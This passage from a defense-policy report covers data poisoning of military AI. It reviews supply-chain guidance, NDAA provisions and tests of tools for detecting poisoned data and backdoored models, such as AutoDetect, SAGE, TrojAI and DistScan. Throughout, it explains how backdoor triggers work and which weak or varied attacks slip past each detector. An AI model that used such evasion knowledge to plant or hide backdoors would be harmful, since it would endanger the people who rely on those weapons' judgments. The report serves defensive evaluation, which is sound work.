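For data and models from outside suppliers, the agencies suggest requiring a formal certificate that the product is free from known compromised data. This is weak protection because it covers only known compromises, so a supplier who has never checked for poison can honestly sign it. A certificate is more useful if it states how the supplier checked. The agencies come close to recommending this when they write that suppliers should ideally provide evidence, such as test results, that their filtering works.

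### The 2026 supply-chain guidance

In March 2026, agencies from eight countries, including the NSA, issued broader guidance on where AI systems and their parts come from. The edition from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), covers models, software, hardware and outside services as well as data, and expands an earlier Australian publication.

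The eight countries' agencies are more cautious about provenance than the 2025 group was. The 2025 group listed provenance tracking among the practical steps owners can take. In the 2026 text, NCSC-NZ and its partners describe lineage tracking, which would show every change since a dataset's creation, as a method still being developed. They also state that hashes and signatures verify data only against its source, so they miss anything that happened before publication.

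Hashes and signatures are mature technologies, and one organization can keep a signed ledger of its own data today. It is much harder to follow an image from a drone unit through a ministry, a labeling company and a foreign partner, because all of them must keep compatible records and be willing to share them.

The March version added a step for external data, according to a summary of changes by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026). An organization should first hold such data on isolated systems, test it automatically for malicious content and poisoning, and move it to internal repositories only if it passes. Even if the tests miss a problem, quarantine gives an honest supplier time to report it before anyone trains on the data. The same advice would suit a commercial library of war footage whose suppliers the buyer doesn't know.

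NCSC-NZ and its partners recommend that organizations keep a bill of materials for each AI system, a list of its components that can include the sources of its training data and its known limitations. They also recommend a registry of the model versions that staff have verified, tested and approved. In the recall example, these records would let the ministry trace model E to model B and model B to version 4.

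They also advise organizations to make sure suppliers report incidents when they discover them, and suggest putting audit rights into contracts. A recall depends heavily on such reports. If a labeling company learned that someone had stolen an employee's key and did not tell its customers, the customers could not use their ledgers to find the affected data, because they would not know which key to search for.

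In a short case study, the agencies write that joint reporting "confirmed that adversarial actors are already poisoning AI training data". The 2025 guidance they link to does not confirm a case. It states in general terms that malicious actors use data poisoning, but it does not identify a victim or an incident.

### Pentagon rules on catalogs and tags

The Pentagon's own binding rules mostly concern finding data and controlling who can see it. In May 2021, the deputy defense secretary issued five "data decrees". According to GovConWire's *Kathleen Hicks Unveils Plans to Make DOD a Data Centric Organization* (2021), they included publishing data assets in a department-wide catalog, sharing data as widely as possible, and using good practices for authentication, encryption and monitoring.

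The Department of War memorandum of January 2026 ordered the CDAO to enforce these decrees, which suggests that compliance had been uneven. It requires catalogs of data and interfaces at every level of classification. The catalogs would help with a recall by showing which systems connect to a compromised store. But a recall also needs a history of the items in each store and a record of the data used to train each model, which a list of stores doesn't provide.

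The memorandum also makes a vendor's ability to deliver its latest models within 30 days of public release a main criterion for buying AI. The 2026 supply-chain guidance recommends verifying and testing each new model version before approving it. Thirty days may be enough to run tests and read a vendor's documents, but not to establish the origin of the training data if the vendor has not already done so. Few vendors could do so for text and pictures collected from the open web.

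The other set of rules comes from zero trust, a security approach that trusts nobody on a network by default. Users must keep proving that they may see or use each piece of data. The Pentagon expects to complete 91 of 152 zero-trust activities, which it calls the "target level", by the end of fiscal 2027 on September 30, 2027, according to *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters* (Lopez, 2025).

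Zero trust relies on tagging, which means attaching standard information to data, such as its classification and who may access it. NSA's *Data Pillar* describes a planned activity in which the department develops algorithms to help its components map data for tagging and sets up a body to oversee the work. The same tags could record who supplied an image and who last changed it. However, officials have mainly explained tagging as a way to control access, and tags that cover only access would not help anyone trace a false label.

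Tagging has also been slow. In February 2025, Lopez reported that the Pentagon's 58 components had completed 14% of the target-level activities. Colonel Gary Kipe, chief of staff of the zero-trust office, said tagging standards were one of two areas where the department most needed to catch up. MeriTalk reported that Randy Resnick, the office's director, described tags and labels as "something that has been missing in the department" and that the Pentagon was preparing new guidance on them.

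The 14% figure is nearly two years old, and the department may have made much progress since then. The Army, for example, has built an AI tool to speed up its own transition, according to Hochenberg (2026) in *Army Innovators Automate Path to Zero Trust with Artificial Intelligence*. But a percentage of completed activities is hard to interpret when offices disagree on what counts as complete. In the Department of the Air Force's *Office of the Chief Information Officer Conducts Zero Trust Update Deep Dive*, officials listed undefined completion criteria among the obstacles to meeting the deadline. GAO reviewed 24 major business IT programs and found that four had no plan for reaching zero trust by 2027.

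Identity management, the other area Kipe described as lagging, bears more directly on provenance. Under the joint guidance, each revision should carry the signature of the person who made it, so the department needs a reliable way to link every key to one person and cancel it when that person leaves. In November 2026 the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's network, was still looking for a company to build a prototype of a department-wide identity system (Mitchell, 2026, *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*). Individual programs can use their own signing keys in the meantime, but an investigator following one contractor across several repositories would have to match the accounts by hand.

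*US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks* (Bernstein, 2026) discusses a reported data breach of Cloud One, the Air Force's main cloud-computing platform. After a breach like this, the owner of a dataset needs to know whether the intruders changed it as well as copied it. An owner who stored signed hashes elsewhere beforehand can find out in hours by recomputing the hashes and comparing them with the stored ones. Without them, the owner has to look for an old backup and hope it predates the intrusion.

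### What Congress required

The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, contains the first of these rules to mention data poisoning by name. Its main deadlines are below.

| Requirement | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Section 1512: department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity and governance | June 16, 2026 |
| Section 1512: report to Congress on current security practices and gaps | August 31, 2026 |
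| Section 1513: security framework for AI that the department acquires | None; status update by June 16, 2026 |
| Section 1533: team to oversee the assessment of AI models | June 2026 |
| Section 1533: framework for assessing AI models | June 2027 |

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) lists the threats that the new policy must address, including model tampering and supply-chain attacks. The policy must also set standards for auditing and monitoring AI systems to protect them from "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". Poisoning would fit several of these categories, but the section does not mention it. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists data poisoning under section 1512, which is probably a mix-up with the next section.

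U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) orders a framework that covers insider threats, tampering and supply-chain risks, explicitly including data poisoning. The section counts the data used to develop an AI system as part of the system. The Defense Department must then write the framework's requirements into its contracting rules for companies that develop, deploy, store or host such systems. A company that labels target images for Maven would probably have to meet these requirements.

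The Section 1513 framework must give priority to the most highly capable AI systems, which probably means large general models. A small detector on a drone may rank low, even though its mistakes can be just as disastrous. The contracting rules apply only to companies, so they would not bind government staff who run a shared repository. The defense secretary must also weigh the security benefit against the harm of slowing AI development, which gives officials a legal argument for leaving out burdensome record-keeping.

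Congress told the department to build the framework on existing programs, such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which checks contractors' security. According to the Washington Examiner opinion article *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, the Pentagon suspended the second phase of that program, due to start in November, on July 13, 2026, and began a review aimed at reducing the burden on companies while preserving security. The suspension does not cancel section 1513, so the department must extend the program while also trying to trim it.

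No policy or report under section 1512 appears to be public, though both deadlines have passed. This is only weak evidence of delay, because the report goes to two congressional committees and the department could restrict the policy to its own staff.

Other provisions affect provenance indirectly. Section 1504 creates a working group on data ontology, meaning shared definitions of terms such as "vehicle" or "unit", so that different offices can combine their data. Shared definitions would also make it easier to recall data across several repositories. Section 1532 bans AI from certain companies and countries, including the Chinese developer DeepSeek, with waivers for purposes such as research. The ban applies to the origin of the finished system, so an American model could comply regardless of where its training images came from.

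Neither section 1512 nor section 1513 specifically requires a program to record which version of a dataset its model learned from. In the recall example, two models were left in doubt because that record was missing. The department could add the requirement when it writes the framework or when the section 1533 team sets its standards. According to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), those standards must include testing procedures and security requirements. Any program that starts training before then can keep the record voluntarily by saving one hash and a list of the images it used.

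## Tests of methods for finding poisoned data

A ministry with poor records of where its data came from can still inspect the data for poison before anyone trains on it, or inspect the finished model for signs of a backdoor. Inspecting the data protects every model later trained on it, but the inspector needs access to the pictures and may have to find a few hundred altered ones among millions. Inspecting a model requires access only to the model, and a ministry has far fewer models than pictures. But by the time there is a model to inspect, the developers have already paid for the training, and they still won't know which pictures caused the problem.

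### Screening images with an autoencoder

Liezenga and colleagues at TNO found that their attack on vehicle detectors worked poorly until they had poisoned 30% to 40% of the images. They also built AutoDetect, a tool for finding the patched images. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a picture into a much smaller set of numbers and then tries to rebuild the picture from them. They trained the autoencoder on everyday photographs from MS COCO, so it learned to rebuild ordinary scenes. It rebuilds an artificial patch badly because the patch looks unlike anything in those scenes.

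AutoDetect compares each picture with its rebuilt version pixel by pixel and averages the error over every square of 25 by 25 pixels. The picture's score is the highest of these averages. The user first runs the tool on a small set of clean images to learn how large the errors normally get, then chooses a cutoff score above which AutoDetect flags a picture. A higher cutoff produces fewer false alarms but misses more patches.

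The researchers measured performance with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned image gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and one that guesses at random has 0.5.

| Method | MS COCO | Military vehicles | VOC2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect | 0.965 | 0.941 | 0.970 |
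| TRACE | 0.924 | | 0.939 |
| PAD | 0.633 | 0.902 | 0.725 |
| PaDiM | 0.637 | 0.538 | 0.555 |

TRACE inspects the trained model, and its figures come from its developers' tests on a YOLO detector. PAD looks for regions that don't fit their surroundings and needs no clean images. PaDiM was developed for factory inspection, to find defects in nearly identical products. Three other factory inspection methods scored about 0.5 on MS COCO, probably because street scenes vary far more than factory products.

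AutoDetect's performance depends heavily on patch size. In MS COCO pictures, its AUROC was 0.503 for patches 10 pixels wide and 0.527 for patches 15 pixels wide. Shrinking the squares to match the patch raised these scores to 0.632 and 0.831, but a defender doesn't know the patch size in advance. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that such small patches can poison a model, though the smallest patch was the most successful in one test of their own attack. AutoDetect also found a checkerboard patch most easily and had more trouble with a picture of a banana in a white border.

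The researchers did not test attacks that use no patch, and they expect AutoDetect to do badly on them. It cannot find a false label on an unaltered photograph because it does not use the labels. They tested only patches added by computer, so it is unclear whether AutoDetect would detect a symbol painted on a real vehicle. They also did not train a detector on a set that AutoDetect had cleaned, which would have shown whether the patches it missed could still create a backdoor.

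### False alarms in a large repository

In these tests every image appeared twice, once clean and once patched, so half of the test set was poisoned. This doesn't inflate AUROC, which compares one poisoned image with one clean image regardless of how many there are of each. But the results don't show how many false alarms a real repository would produce.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of poisoned images and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. That is slightly worse than AutoDetect, which sorted 95% of images correctly on VOC2007. The table applies the detector's rates to a balanced test set, to a repository of one million images with 250 poisoned ones, and to a program that has taken all 3,000 of that repository's pictures of one launcher, including all the poisoned ones.

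| Collection | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged | Share of flagged images that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 test images, half poisoned | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 3,000 launcher pictures, 250 poisoned | 225 | about 138 | 62% |
| 1 million images, 250 poisoned | 225 | about 50,000 | 0.4% |

In the full repository, a reviewer who spent ten seconds on each flagged picture would need about 17 working days and would find one poisoned picture in every 223, if they recognized it. The reviewer couldn't tell from the number of flags whether the repository was poisoned, because a clean repository of this size would produce about 50,000 flags, give or take about 220 by chance, and the poison adds only about 210.

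The owner could skip the review and delete everything flagged. This would remove 5% of the clean images and leave 25 poisoned ones, fewer than nearly all of the published attacks needed. That may be worthwhile for a repository with plenty of data, but the deleted clean images would not be a random sample. AutoDetect gives high scores to patterns that were rare in the everyday photographs it was trained on, so the deletions would probably include a disproportionate number of images showing camouflage netting and unusual markings, which a weapon model needs.

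The middle row is more encouraging, because the program's reviewers would have only about 360 pictures to check, which would take an hour, and most of them would be poisoned. Screening therefore works best on narrow selections, which are also where a fixed number of poisoned images does the most harm. A program should screen the data it takes even if the repository's owner has already screened the whole repository.

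### A guarantee and its conditions

AutoDetect relies on a guess about what poisoned data looks like. Without making such a guess, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* that a statistical test can detect a backdoor attack if the attack works well enough.

The Conformal Separability Test compares a model trained on data known to be clean with a model trained on suspect data. Given a picture, each model produces a set of plausible labels instead of one answer. The sets are built with conformal prediction, which guarantees that a set made at error level ε contains the true label at least 1 − ε of the time. The guarantee requires that the examples are equally likely in any order.

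If both datasets are clean and independent, both prediction sets contain the true label with probability at least (1 − ε)². With ε at 5%, that is 90.25%, so the two sets should have no label in common at most 9.75% of the time. Suppose an attacker has poisoned the suspect model so that it labels any fighter jet with a small magenta square as an airliner. For a picture of such a jet, the clean model's set includes "fighter jet" but not "airliner", while the poisoned model's set contains only "airliner". Because the attack worked, the sets don't overlap, and the test flags the picture.

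In experiments with patches on traffic signs, the test's miss rate for poisoned pictures was 1.2 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier method, and its false alarm rate was 0.4 points lower. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday pictures, both rates were slightly lower than the earlier method's. Esfandiari and colleagues also detected Witches' Brew, a label-preserving attack that other researchers had expected this type of test to miss.

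The proof depends on several conditions that a military repository may not meet:

- The defender needs a clean dataset for the same task. A frozen, signed version from before the suspected tampering might serve, if nobody had poisoned that one too.
- The attack must work on the picture being tested, so that the poisoned model is confident in the attacker's label and the clean model rejects it. TNO's attack seldom fooled the detectors more than half the time, so the guarantee would cover only some of its pictures.
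- The defender must run the test on pictures that contain the trigger. The researchers had 500 patched pictures ready because they had designed the patch. A ministry that doesn't know the trigger could try the newest images in the repository, but the published experiments used only pictures that neither model had trained on.
- The model must choose one label from a fixed list. The proof doesn't cover detectors, which also have to find the objects.

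Esfandiari and colleagues also excluded attacks that add genuine, correctly labeled pictures to create a misleading pattern. The stars on peacetime armor closely resemble such an attack, because the pictures and labels are accurate and only the scene is staged.

An attack can escape the test by being weak, and a weak attack could still do serious harm in a weapon.

### Cleaning from a few verified examples

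Many cleaning methods need 100 to 1,000 images verified as clean, and one needs a fifth of the whole training set. These methods also fail easily if some of those images are in fact poisoned. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) describe in *SAGE* an experiment in which one poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones made a detector do worse than random choice. AutoDetect's developers used 99 clean images for the military set and did not test what happens if one is poisoned. A curator who picked 99 images at random from a collection with 1% of its images poisoned would have a 63% chance of including at least one poisoned image.

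SAGE, which the US Army and Navy research offices partly funded, uses fewer examples but includes poisoned ones. In the standard setup an expert verifies 22 images, two clean ones from each of ten classes and two poisoned ones. A neural network trained on a separate collection turns every picture into a list of numbers, arranged so that similar pictures get similar lists. SAGE then scores each remaining picture i with

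g_i = Σ_j w_ij·v_j / Σ_j w_ij,

where v_j is 1 if verified picture j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and the weight w_ij grows with the similarity between the two pictures. If the two poisoned examples have a total weight of 6 and the 20 clean ones a total weight of 4, the score is 0.6. SAGE removes every picture that scores 0.5 or more.

Han and colleagues tested SAGE on CIFAR-10 with 500 of the 50,000 training pictures poisoned but correctly labeled. Against three attacks that make a model misclassify one chosen picture, SAGE found more than 480 of the 500 poisoned pictures on average and removed at most 2% of the data. About 35% to 51% of the removed pictures were clean. The attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time, compared with up to 100% without a defense. Another method, EPIC, held one of these attacks to similar success rates but discarded about 40% of the training data.

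SAGE did less well against backdoors. The table compares its results with those of FLARE, the competing method that best suppressed three of the four attacks. Accuracy is the share of ordinary pictures that the retrained model classified correctly.

| Backdoor attack | Success with no defense | Success after SAGE | Accuracy after SAGE | Success after FLARE | Accuracy after FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
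| Narcissus | 91% | 13% | 93% | 5% | 54% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 27% | 95% | 7% | 55% |
| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 46% | 95% | 10% | 46% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 34% | 94% | 7% | 49% |

FLARE stopped the backdoors, but it did so by discarding so much data that the models became nearly useless. SAGE kept the models accurate, but the backdoor could still hide an armored vehicle from a detector 46% of the time.

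Someone must also find the two poisoned examples. If 1% of the pictures are poisoned, an expert checking at random would need about 200 checks on average to find two. With 250 poisoned pictures in a million, the expert would need about 8,000 checks and might not recognize the poisoned pictures. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of the poisoned pictures whose labels were correct. Investigating a stolen signing key would be more practical, since it narrows the search to the pictures signed with that key. If experts confirm a few of those as poisoned, SAGE could look for similar ones that arrived under other names.

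This works only if the undiscovered poison resembles the examples. An attacker could vary the poisoned pictures, probably making each one less effective, and a second attacker's pictures might look nothing like the first's. Han and colleagues describe the attack with varied pictures but didn't test it. They also warn that SAGE may do worse on images unlike ordinary photographs, so its results are little evidence of how it would do on radar images. SAGE removed about 200 clean pictures when the researchers took two clean examples from each class, but between 1,500 and 2,200 when they picked the clean examples at random.

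### Looking for backdoors in finished models

Military programs often buy models, or start from pretrained ones, without seeing the training data. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started the TrojAI program in 2020 with this situation in mind. According to the program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), test teams led by NIST trained many models, hid backdoors in some of them, and kept the test models on their own servers. Research teams submitted software that examined each model and estimated the probability of a backdoor.

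Weight analysis, one of the two approaches the teams settled on, looks for statistical oddities in a model's internal numbers. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has similar clean and backdoored models for comparison. It would suit the small detectors on drones if a ministry trained enough comparison models.

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger by searching, for each label, for a small pattern that makes the model give that label to almost any picture. Doing this to a clean model usually takes a large alteration, so if a small patch makes a model label almost every picture a truck, the model probably has a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call this arguably the program's most successful approach, although it takes much more computing.

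In the two object-detection rounds, trigger inversion by a Purdue University team reached AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.93. In the image-classification rounds of 2020 and early 2021, the same team scored 0.90 to 0.92, while a team from Indiana University scored between 0.61 and 0.71 in three of them. In a 2024 round on language models, two teams scored a perfect 1.00. These figures somewhat overstate how well the approach performs, because they come from the 17 of 24 detection rounds in which it worked.

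The detectors often failed on models from other rounds. The test teams ran detectors from each of three successive image-classification rounds on the models from the other two. None of the December 2020 detectors did well on the February 2021 models, although the task was the same and the rounds were only a few months apart. Some of the February detectors did work on the earlier models. Reese and colleagues found that many detectors were sensitive to how long and how fast a model was trained, and an attacker's model will not match the defender's practice models in such details.

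Some detectors also did worse on weaker backdoors. Backdoors in the 2024 language-model round had to work more than 95% of the time. The test teams later tried the best detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. Four detectors with perfect scores in the original round lost accuracy, and the worst fell to about the level of guessing. In an earlier round on question-answering models, however, weaker backdoors barely affected the results. Weaker backdoors matter because an attacker who expects to display a trigger many times may be content with one that works a third of the time.

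Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, studied a newer kind of backdoor, in which one trigger disrupts every detection in the scene. Trigger inversion did badly against it because that method searches for a trigger that turns one particular class into another. Their method, DistScan, instead checks the classes of the many overlapping boxes a detector proposes before it discards duplicates. In a clean model, these classes appear in roughly the same proportions as in the training data. Backdoor training skews the proportions even when no trigger is present. Over 288 models, DistScan told clean from backdoored ones 97% of the time, compared with about 70% for the best applicable rival.

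The 97% is a best case, since Wang and colleagues chose the cutoff that worked best on those same models. DistScan also needs accurate counts of each class in the training data. If an attacker relabeled tanks as trucks in the repository, the repository's counts would contain the same error, and the comparison might not reveal it.

Scanners can also raise false alarms on clean models. Reese and colleagues found that accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, can look like planted backdoors. A scanner might flag a radar classifier trained on MSTAR for this reason. The warning would still be useful to a weapon program, because an enemy can exploit an accidental shortcut as easily as a planted one.

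False alarms are easier to handle when scanning models than when scanning images because there are fewer models to check. If 20 of 1,000 models have backdoors, a scanner that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the clean models will flag 67 models, 18 of which have backdoors. Engineers could examine all 67, but each false alarm might delay a weapon for weeks.

The program also tested ways to repair a model or to block inputs that carry a trigger. In one experiment on traffic-sign classifiers, software that corrected the models' internal signals cut the attack success rate to 7%, while the repaired models still classified 96% of clean pictures correctly. The software used 300 reference pictures from the right domain and was less effective with unrelated ones. Reese and colleagues regard complete removal as an unsolved problem and warn that defenders cannot be certain a repaired model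 is clean.

### Upstream data in US weapons testing

Before the Pentagon fields a major weapon, testers try it under realistic conditions and attack it as hackers would. Whether they also examine its model's training data depends on how early in the weapon's development the testing rules apply.

The central document for AI is the Department of Defense's *DoDM 5000.101* (2024), a manual on operational and live-fire testing of the AI-enabled and autonomous systems that the department acquires. A shared repository run by another office is usually not part of the acquisition, so its owner could argue that the manual doesn't apply to it.

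The older rules on cyber testing come closer to covering repositories. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) says that cyber tests during operational testing may include "other systems that input or exchange information with the system under test". This would cover a repository that sends a weapon live target locations. But a repository that supplied training pictures two years earlier exchanges nothing with the finished weapon, so a program manager could reasonably leave it out. The provision also lists software, network administrators and supporting documents, but not training data. It is unclear how much this wording still matters, because the 2024 manual implements a newer instruction on operational testing.

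Department of Defense manuals set out the required testing, and the department's guidebooks explain how to do it, according to a briefing by CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information center. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers tests during a system's development, when replacing bad training data is still fairly cheap. But the office in charge of this testing calls the methods and tools for assessing AI "still emerging" in the department's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*. The TrojAI results support this, since a scanner that is excellent on one set of models may fail on the next. A team that wants to check for poisoned data has to choose its own methods and justify their cost.

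A team that doesn't control the repository can still screen its own copy of the data, and the false alarms are manageable for a narrow selection like the launcher pictures. The team can also ask the owner which version of the data it received and how many images are in each class, a count DistScan needs. The owner can provide both without releasing more pictures. If the owner refuses, the team can scan the finished model with several tools. In TrojAI, combining detectors from different research teams worked better than combining several from one team.

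Unlike laboratory researchers, testers also have real vehicles and a range to drive them on. They can film the same truck and the same tank with and without various markings, including any that the enemy has been seen to use, and check whether the model's answer changes. Whoever poisoned the repository could not have altered this footage. Testers can't try every possible marking, so a model that passes might still have a backdoor. But if a painted symbol reliably makes the model label a tank as a truck, they have good reason to hold back the model and can tell the repository's owner which symbol to search for.
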